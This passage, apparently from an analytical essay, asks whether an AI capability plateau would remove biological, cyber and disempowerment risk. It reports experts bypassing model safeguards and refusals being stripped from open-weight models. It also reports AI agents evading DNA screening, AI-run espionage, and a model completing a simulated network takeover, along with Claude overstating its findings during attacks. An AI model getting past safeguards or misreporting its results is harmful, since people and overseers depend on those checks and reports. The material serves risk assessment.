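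A laboratory trial with 2026 models would settle some of this, but apparently nobody has published one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small, paper-only trial of whether Beam helped beginners more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model they could already download. The result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

### How a modest uplift changes the total

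A small increase in the chance of success can matter a great deal if one success would kill millions. The expected number of deaths each year is the number of people who try, times each person's chance of success, times the deaths per success. In the following table, the uplifts are the trial's estimate and the top of its interval, and all the other numbers are invented. A success is assumed to kill ten million people.

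| Case | People who try each year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Uplift of 1.4 | 100 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 14,000 |
| Uplift of 2.6 | 100 | 2.6 in 100,000 | 26,000 |
| Uplift of 1.4, and twice as many people try | 200 | 1.4 in 100,000 | 28,000 |
| The same, but defences stop half the attempts that would have succeeded | 200 | 0.7 in 100,000 | 14,000 |

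Expected deaths are an average over many possible years. In nearly all of them nobody would die, and in a few of them ten million people would.

The 1 in 100,000 figure already accounts for obstacles that AI doesn't reduce, such as obtaining materials. These obstacles keep the figure low without shrinking the percentage by which AI raises it. Applying the uplift from one laboratory task to a whole attack gives only a rough guess, because AI might help with several tasks, in which case the gains could multiply, or it might not help at all.

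The number of people who try may matter as much as their skill. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give that expertise to people who already have the motive. Some of them might never have tried without AI's help, which is why the fourth row doubles the number of attempts.

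Forecasters expect a weaker effect than this model would suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On a simple reading, they attribute about a quarter of the present risk to beginners, since 5 × 1/4 + 3/4 = 2. Laboratory accidents and attacks by experts would make up the rest, and a beginner's uplift is weak evidence about those risks.

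The risk would keep accumulating during a plateau. With an uplift of 1.4 and 100 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is about 0.14% in any year but about 4% over thirty years. To lower the risk, people would have to make attempts rarer or less likely to succeed.

### Mass death and extinction

The trials and the virology test cover known pathogens and ordinary laboratory problems, so they are much more relevant to mass death than to extinction. Known diseases can kill millions of people. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, or about 3% of humanity.

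To cause extinction directly, a disease would have to spread to almost everyone despite quarantines, including people on remote islands, and kill nearly all of them despite natural differences in resistance. No known disease has come close. Such a weapon would have to be new, and Anthropic thinks existing models cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Even a model that reached CB-2 would not necessarily make extinction possible, because that level refers to weapons that could cause a catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. A severe pandemic might also lead to an existential catastrophe indirectly, for example if governments collapsed and never recovered, but a laboratory trial cannot measure that risk.

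Premise 4 looks weak when applied to a catastrophe. Existing models may already give useful help to someone with basic training, and Anthropic describes the risk remaining after its safeguards as low "but still not negligible". The premise looks much stronger when applied to extinction. A sceptic could reasonably believe that a plateau at the late-2026 level would make an engineered extinction very unlikely but leave some risk of an attack that killed millions.

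### Refusals, filters and downloadable models

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers. When Claude Fable 5's new biology classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model answers instead.

These safeguards have improved but are not reliable against skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. This took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A beginner would presumably need much longer on the second model. The institute found much less progress on some other companies' models.

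Refusals and classifiers offer little protection in open-weight models because users can easily remove them. The institute mentions early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can stop a model from learning harmful skills, though nobody knows how well this works in practice. Open-weight models lag the frontier by months rather than years, so the best of them probably now match the general ability of the models that prompted the precautions of mid-2025.

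Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 shows why this is difficult to reverse. If people can already download one dangerous model, releasing another equally dangerous one adds little risk. Every later developer can make the same argument, and each may be right, but the risk stays at the level the first release created.

### Screening orders for DNA

A plan for a biological weapon does no harm until somebody makes the pathogen. Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised companies, which gives those companies a chance to intervene. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier who screens orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a guarded model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

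In the United States, a 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The framework had relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, federally funded researchers may buy only from certified suppliers, who must use screening software that a government agency has tested. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

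The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out large gaps. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move to verified screening real progress, while Kevin Esvelt of MIT says that some of the key wording remains vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about machines already in use. NTI mainly objects that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and it wants Congress to pass a law that does. The agency responsible for testing may also lack the money to do it properly.

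Other countries need rules too, since about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. Large exporters seem more likely to adopt the requirements this way than small companies that sell only in their own country.

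Screening will also have to keep up with AI. The review of AI and biosecurity reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert on a test of evading screening. A plateau would help because tests of screening software against the strongest models would stay relevant for years. Gronvall regards screening as only one of many defences. She also wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would save lives in a pandemic whether it began with an attack, an accident or an infected animal.

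## Specialised scientific AI tools

The general-purpose models in the previous section mostly help people apply existing biological knowledge. A specialised scientific tool, an AI system trained for one scientific domain, can produce designs nobody has seen before. According to premise 2 (breadth), no such tool will pass L in a dangerous field once general models stop improving.

Chatbots and scientific tools learn in the same basic way, but they learn from different data and people check their outputs differently. The table compares GPT-3 (a predecessor of ChatGPT) with AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind's protein model) and Evo 2 (a genome model from the Arc Institute and its partners).

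| | GPT-3 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Evo 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Text | About 170,000 measured protein shapes | About 9 trillion letters of DNA |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 93 million | 40 billion |
| Produces | Text | The shape of a protein | DNA sequences |
| How people check it | Ratings by people, or questions with known answers | Comparison with a shape measured in a laboratory | Building the DNA and seeing whether it works in a cell |

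### AlphaFold and an earlier plateau

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, researchers have held a contest in which programs predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best score stayed around 40 out of 100 from 2006 to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes their 2024 successor, AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules.

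The field had advanced by 2018, even though the contest results in 2016 could reasonably have suggested a plateau. The abilities of general-purpose AI would not have helped anyone predict the change either. GPT-3, which came out in the same year as AlphaFold 2, got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right. A specialised tool has therefore already far outperformed general models in one scientific field, though not a dangerous one.

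### Why these tools could outlast a general stall

Whether scientific tools keep improving after general models plateau depends partly on what caused the plateau. A shortage of human-written text would hardly affect the scientific tools, because their data come from sequencing machines and laboratories. Researchers publish more DNA sequences every year.

A shortage of money or chips would affect specialised scientific tools less than chatbots. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each letter of DNA, so Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9 trillion letters of training data, needed about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take an H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed about 1.5 million hours, and cost about $3 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A $1 billion training run for a general model costs over 300 times as much. If investors stopped paying for such runs,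 a research institute could still afford to train a successor to Evo 2.

Governments might also deliberately stop progress in general models by restricting very large training runs. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether the compute used to train a biological tool is a good guide to how capable or risky it is. A limit on compute could therefore stop chatbots from improving but still let someone train a dangerous genome model.

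Scientific tools can also benefit from quick automatic checks. A program like AlphaFold can predict within minutes whether a new protein would fold as its designer intended, so researchers can discard many bad designs without making them. Some laboratories also automate the experiments. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems that design proteins, build them, test them and use the results to improve the model.

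A lack of better algorithms is the cause most likely to stop both, since developers of scientific tools borrow heavily from language models.

### Why they could stall first

Biologists have many DNA sequences but few measurements of what those sequences do. AlphaFold 2 could learn from 170,000 protein shapes because scientists had spent about fifty years collecting them. Nobody has a comparable collection that links changes in viral genomes to the diseases they cause. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, finds that biological models have limited ability to predict pathogenesis, the process by which an infection produces disease.

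Experiments are also slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI-generated designs often fail to work, so researchers still have to test them. If building and testing a batch takes two weeks, a laboratory can complete 26 rounds a year, while a model learning to program can complete 26 rounds in minutes. Dangerous properties are especially hard to study because laws and treaties restrict the experiments. A secret state programme might ignore those restrictions, but it would still have to wait for results.

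Despite these obstacles, researchers in 2025 used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, based on ΦX174, a small, well-studied virus. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses, some quite unlike any known in nature. These viruses do not infect people, and doctors hope to use similar ones against bacteria that resist antibiotics.

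Designing a human pathogen would be a large step beyond designing a virus like ΦX174. ΦX174 has about 5,400 letters of genetic code, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes covid. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, one study found that Evo 2's working viruses stayed close to known relatives, and others found that its sequences reproduced the large-scale organisation of natural genomes poorly. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

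Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the released model further, although the resulting model performed only modestly on the task they tested. Excluding data can delay a dangerous use of an open-weight model, but anyone with the data and enough skill can train the model on it.

### A drug-discovery model and toxic molecules

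Some misuse would be possible even if AI stopped improving. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with a model they used to look for new medicines. The model normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic, but the researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules. These included known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be even more toxic, though the researchers did not make any of them.

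It is unsettling that such a small change was enough, but the experiment is weak evidence that this kind of tool could lead to a catastrophe. The model only predicted that the new molecules were toxic, and an attacker would still have to make them. Chemists have known about nerve agents since the 1930s, so a shortage of poisons was never attackers' main obstacle. Chemicals also don't multiply or spread from person to person as a virus does, so an attacker would need enormous quantities to kill millions of people.

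### Redesigned proteins and the DNA screening patch

Protein-design tools could also weaken DNA screening, because they can generate sequences that differ greatly from those in the suppliers' databases but encode proteins that may do the same harm. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether such sequences would get past the screening. According to heise online's *Study*, they used open-source AI to create over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, and thousands got through.

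The researchers then worked with suppliers to repair the software before publishing the result. The repaired software caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so it does not show how many of the variants would have been harmful.

The repair is a clear success for defenders, but it responded to the design tools of the time. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre points out that predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet is harder. A plateau in chatbots would not make such predictions easier. Suppliers could rely on one set of repairs for years only if protein-design tools had also stopped improving.

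### What the 23% figure means

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have produced the broadest assessment of these tools, the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools. They found over 1,100 tools from 76 countries, in categories such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, and assessed 57 of the most capable in detail.

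Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that each tool's overall rating combines its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the numbers for the two higher ratings.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the researchers recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action to reduce the risk, as a high priority |
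| Amber | 15 | 26% | Case-by-case review |
| The rest | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, referring to the 13 red tools. The figure describes the 57 selected tools, not all 1,100, and it doesn't mean that anyone has shown those 13 could help produce a weapon. Availability affects the rating, so a very capable tool that a company kept private could rate lower than a weaker one that anyone can download. The percentage could therefore rise without any improvement in AI if developers released tools they had kept private.

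According to the International AI Safety Report, 61.5% of the red tools, or eight tools, are fully open source. The rating method probably raises that share, since open-source tools are easier to obtain. However, the researchers found no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and its accessibility, so developers apparently weren't keeping the more dangerous tools more private. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that outsiders can't check the ratings because the index does not name the 57 tools.

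The tools' ages bear more directly on premise 2. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, according to Zakaria. Because the researchers were looking for the most capable tools, their choice of mostly recent releases suggests that the tools were getting better. A growing number of tools wouldn't by itself prove this.

### Whether only experts can use them

One objection is that only experts can make much use of these tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own code and interpret technical results. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguished language models, which could lower barriers for non-experts, from design tools, which would extend what sophisticated groups can do.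 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reported no known case of anyone misusing a biological tool to cause real harm.

Sandbrink also expected the two technologies to converge, and general models can now do some of the expert's work. The Frontier Model Forum argues that they don't have to advance biology themselves, only make existing tools easier to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that they could carry out initial interactions with such tools. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Claude has autonomously designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests. Researchers still know little about how much this helps beginners, who would also have to do the laboratory work.

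If general models can operate these tools, a plateau in general models is less reassuring. Suppose they stop improving in 2027, when they are just good enough to run most biology software. In 2032 the same models could run the much better software available by then, so their users could do more.

Even if only experts benefited, premise 2 could be false, because it concerns what the tools can do, not how many people can use them. Well-funded experts are also the people most likely to attempt a new weapon. The argument that a plateau would prevent engineered extinction relied on general models being unable to replace the rare specialists such a weapon requires. But a better design tool might do part of those specialists' work even if general models never could.

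### A plateau in one field at a time

The argument therefore works only if AI has stopped improving in every dangerous field. METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index can't show this, because they measure general models and would stay flat even if a new genome model doubled the success rate of its designs. Protein prediction has a regular public contest, but many other fields have nothing like it.

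The premise is harder to satisfy because it covers many fields. Suppose that general models have stalled and that each of the eight categories in the Global Risk Index has a 90% chance of having stalled too. If the categories are independent, the chance that all eight have stalled is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If only three of them could ever be dangerous, the chance that those three have stalled is 73%. A shared cause, such as a lack of new algorithms, would raise both figures.

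Zakaria says the boundaries between design tools, biological foundation models and general AI are blurring. If a chatbot stopped improving in general, its developer could still train it on DNA and protein data, and it might then improve only at biology.

A sceptic has a reasonable case in some fields. For example, missing data and slow experiments could keep tools from designing new human pathogens for a long time, perhaps decades. But this argument depends on the difficulties of virology, and would be just as strong if chatbots were still improving. To defend premise 2, a sceptic needs a comparable argument for every other field in which a specialised tool could be dangerous.

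## Cyberattacks

A model that can run commands on a computer can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas beginners who got help from AI in biology still had to do the laboratory work themselves. Cyberattacks are therefore a harder test for premise 4, especially since OpenAI has already given several models its highest danger rating for hacking. But breaking into a system is not enough to cause a catastrophe, since victims can often repair the damage within days.

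### Break-ins by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic described what it called the first reported espionage campaign conducted largely by AI. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

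These were real organisations with real defences, and only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. The attackers wanted information and did not try to destroy anything. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence to verify its account. If the account is right, AI could already multiply the amount of work a skilled team could do in 2025. The attacks don't show whether an unskilled group could have done the same, or whether Claude could have shut down a power grid.

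To test whether AI models could carry out a complete attack, the UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps. It estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, though with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance.

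The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Active defenders could greatly reduce the model's success rate. If security staff had a 5% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, the chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended network would then succeed about 12% of the time. If the staff had a 20% chance at each step, it would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

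OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level. The definition of that level refers to well-protected systems but does not require any particular amount of damage, so a model could qualify by breaking into fifty hospital networks that were all working again the next day. The rating is also not a record of attacks on live targets with defenders at work. OpenAI's agents did face real defenders in the July attack on Hugging Face, and those defenders shut them out within days.

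### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Some discoveries could make attacks easier long after AI stopped improving. On 2 December 2026, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. One of the agencies was the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. In a joint statement, the agencies said the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked companies to upgrade quickly. They credited AI models with solving very hard mathematical problems, but did not explicitly say that a model made the discoveries or specify which systems they affect.

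Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other technology companies backed a faster upgrade the same day. Their support doesn't show what AI contributed either.

AI's role is clearer in four papers that Anthropic had released two days earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found the results using unreleased Claude models. Reporters disagree about whether the agencies had these papers in mind. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) connects the papers to what the agencies said. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) calls the connection unclear, because the agencies referred to several companies and the NSA did not change the standards that Anthropic had studied.

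Those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting the standards because a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum effects, could break much of the older encryption. Nobody has built one that large. Anthropic's main paper describes how such a machine could attack some lattice problems, with the computation needed growing unusually slowly as the problems get bigger.

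A simplified example shows why mathematicians care about this. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. If the attack instead takes n^(log₂ n) steps, a formula of the same general kind as Anthropic's, the same doubling multiplies the work by only about 131,000.

At the sizes people use, however, the new attack is far slower than older ones, which are already impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, says that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that rumours that AI had broken RSA, an older method that protects much of the internet, were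 false. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

These papers don't make a catastrophe possible today, but they show how a discovery made before a plateau can remain a risk during it. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, human mathematicians could still build on the papers. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, though nobody knows whether any improvement will threaten the real standards. Engineers would also keep working on quantum computers, whose progress doesn't depend on AI. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a plateau wouldn't protect the data they have already copied.

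Discoveries that help defenders last just as long. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may be open to fewer attacks. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that in July, Claude Mythos Preview had helped find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. It is much better to find such a weakness in a proposal than in a standard that banks already use.

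### Whether software flaws run out

Most attacks exploit mistakes in software or in how people use it, not weak mathematics. In his 2014 talk *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair leaves attackers with noticeably fewer ways in if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, attackers can use another one.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter found some evidence that software flaws run out. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. People reported flaws in its oldest code less often as time passed, but the decline was slow. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the flaws that people eventually reported in that code. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

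*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studies over 200 exploits for undisclosed software flaws. It estimates that outsiders would discover only about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. The exploits and the flaws they relied on survived for 6.9 years on average. These results suggest that software has many flaws, because people searching separately seldom find the same one. Repairing a hundred flaws may therefore remove few of those an attacker has kept secret.

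But attackers and defenders using the same AI model would probably find many of the same flaws. After a plateau, a company could search its software for flaws before release, using AI as good as any attacker's.

The number of flaws still affects how thorough defenders have to be. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each flaw, and defenders repair either 95% or 99.9% of the flaws before the attacker can use them. If the two searches are independent, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is as follows.

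| Flaws that AI at L could find | Defenders repair 95% | Defenders repair 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 39% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 9.5% |

The numbers are invented, and an attacker searching with the same model as the defenders would have somewhat lower chances. The numbers suggest that defenders could cope even with many flaws, but only if they repaired nearly all of them. Mozilla's progress with Firefox is encouraging, but Firefox is an easy case because one organisation controls the code and has the staff to repair it.

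A sceptic therefore has a good argument about well-maintained software, but flaws must be fixed as well as found. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's discoveries in April, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

### Systems that go without repairs

A patch also protects only the people who install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that a malicious program called WannaCry exploited two months later. WannaCry still spread to computers in more than 150 countries, including some at many British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

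Industrial equipment is harder to update than office computers, because an operator may have to stop a pump or a turbine to do it, and some devices can't take updates at all. Suppose a water company replaces its control equipment evenly over 15 years. Five years into a plateau, two-thirds of the old equipment would still be in use, and the same AI could still exploit it. Replacement doesn't always help. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

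The American plan for new encryption shows roughly how long repairs take when a government makes them a priority. Agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The remaining systems have until 2035. One reason for the delay is that many applications and devices come with their own cryptography, so organisations have to update each one separately.

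CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately. This can protect an old machine without changing its software. But it takes staff and money, and a security executive quoted by Otto expects critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources to struggle most. For them, a plateau would be a long period in which attackers' tools got cheaper while old flaws remained unfixed.

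### How quickly past victims recovered

Cyberattacks have already disrupted electricity, hospitals and shipping. In most cases the worst was over within days.

| Attack | What it disrupted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian electricity companies, December 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | At least 80 of 236 hospital and other health trusts in England | About a week |
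| NotPetya, June 2017 | The shipping company Maersk, among many others | About ten days to rebuild Maersk's main systems |
| Irish health service, May 2021 | Nearly all its computer systems | About four months to restore them fully |

In 2015, Ukrainian engineers restored power by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand, though their control systems stayed damaged for much longer. Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck. According to Andy Greenberg in *Wired*, the attack destroyed nearly every copy of a database it needed to rebuild its network. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack.

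In the Irish case, the attackers handed over the key to unlock the data within a week, but the health service still took months to restore everything. Doctors used paper records and postponed many appointments.

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock a hospital's data and demand money, killed between 42 and 67 American Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the total for all patients would be higher, but even 100 times the estimate would be far below a million deaths.

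NotPetya, which spread around the world, did about $10 billion of damage, according to an American government estimate. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to $13 trillion, or about 1,300 times the damage from NotPetya.

### What a worse attack would require

Unlike past cyberattacks, a catastrophic one would have to disable many essential systems at once, stop people from restoring them by hand or from backups, and last long enough for shortages of water, food and medicine to kill people.

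*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack that damages 50 generators and cuts off power to 93 million people in the northeastern United States. It estimates the economic cost at $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the worst version. American government researchers showed that cyberattacks can in principle do this kind of physical damage when they destroyed a large diesel generator in a 2007 test. Replacing a large transformer can now take two years or more. But even the worst version would cost less than a tenth of $13 trillion.

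Hurricane Maria gives a rough idea of the death toll from a long blackout. It destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that there were 2,975 excess deaths over the following months, or about 0.09% of the population. If the same proportion of Americans died in a national blackout, the toll would be about 300,000. The storm itself caused some of the Puerto Rican deaths, which makes the comparison too pessimistic. But Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland. If a whole continent lost power, much less help would be available, and the death rate could be far higher.

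AI could make it easier to attack many systems at once. The attackers who struck Ukraine in 2015 spent months preparing to cut the power supplied by three companies. The United States has about 3,000 electricity companies with different equipment, so preparing attacks on many of them would take a human team far more work. If each attack took a team six months to prepare, a hundred would take 50 years of a team's work. If AI did 85% of that work, which is the middle of Anthropic's estimated range for AI's share of the espionage campaign, the human share would fall to seven and a half years, and several teams could divide it.

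The attackers would still have to avoid detection everywhere until they were ready, because one discovery could warn all the other companies. They would also need to keep systems down while thousands of people worked to restore them. No published test shows that AI can do either. Late-2026 AI is probably good enough to help a capable group cause serious damage, perhaps more than any past cyberattack. There is much weaker evidence that it could help anyone kill millions of people by damaging infrastructure, and an extinction caused this way looks very implausible. An attack on nuclear command systems could kill far more people by starting a war.

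The motives of likely attackers also limit the risk. Criminals usually want victims who can pay, and governments risk retaliation. A group that wanted mass death would be harder to deter, but such groups have mostly lacked the skill so far. After a plateau, they could eventually get open-weight models at L without safeguards. Their remaining obstacles would then be the defences and how fast people could recover.

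Some of those defences are simple. An electricity company can keep backups disconnected from its network, store spare transformers and train staff to operate substations by hand. These measures would work against a human attacker as well as an AI. But they cost money every year, and a company trying to cut spending might remove the manual switches and dismiss the people who know how to use them. The same attack that caused a six-hour blackout in 2015 could then cause one that lasted for weeks, even if AI had not improved.

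## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

An electricity company that dismisses everyone who can run its substations by hand becomes dependent on its control software, even without an attack. Gradual disempowerment could follow if companies, governments and the media also dismissed the people who can do most of their work without AI.

### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best-known version of the argument. It has five steps.

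1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's labour, attention and consent. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks strikes, lower tax revenue and soldiers who refuse orders.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another. Managers and officials adopt it because their rivals do.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people lose their means of applying pressure.
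4. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
5. Eventually people cannot win their influence back.

The table gives examples of how the effects could reinforce one another.

| System | What it needs from people | What AI could change | Effect on the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and wages to spend | Companies grow without hiring, and sell mostly to other companies | AI owners can spend more on lobbying and advertising |
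| Culture | People who write, teach, argue and keep each other company | AI produces most of what people read and watch | Voters and customers learn about the world mainly from AI |
| State | Taxpayers, officials, soldiers and voters | Governments can raise money and keep order without public cooperation | Laws favour the companies that fund and run the state |

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent people from losing influence over institutions, since this could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. They also think this loss could end in human extinction, because people need land, energy and food, and an economy that no longer served them might use those for something else.

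Some researchers compare a future state that relies on AI to countries that live on oil. A government funded by oil depends less on educated, cooperative taxpayers, and many such governments treat their citizens badly. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its government still serves its citizens well. Laws and habits can evidently keep a government responsive for decades after it becomes able to ignore people, though Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country.

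### Many small harms and one shock

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions may work smoothly while ignoring people, whereas Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends in a collapse. She illustrates it with an imagined 2040 in which the world has suffered for years from manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust the news cannot agree on what happened, and governments busy with riots at home fail to cooperate while regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

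She contrasts this with a sudden takeover. The harm comes from many AI systems instead of one, spreads through particular groups of institutions instead of everywhere at once, and builds up slowly, with partial recoveries along the way.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, citing how quickly covid disrupted economies everywhere. This helps explain how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Economies recovered from covid, partly because connected countries could share vaccines. The attack in her scenario also goes far beyond anything AI has done in tests. However, the final shock could equally be a natural pandemic or an ordinary war, so a plateau would not rule out such a shock.

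### Replacing workers and replacing judgment

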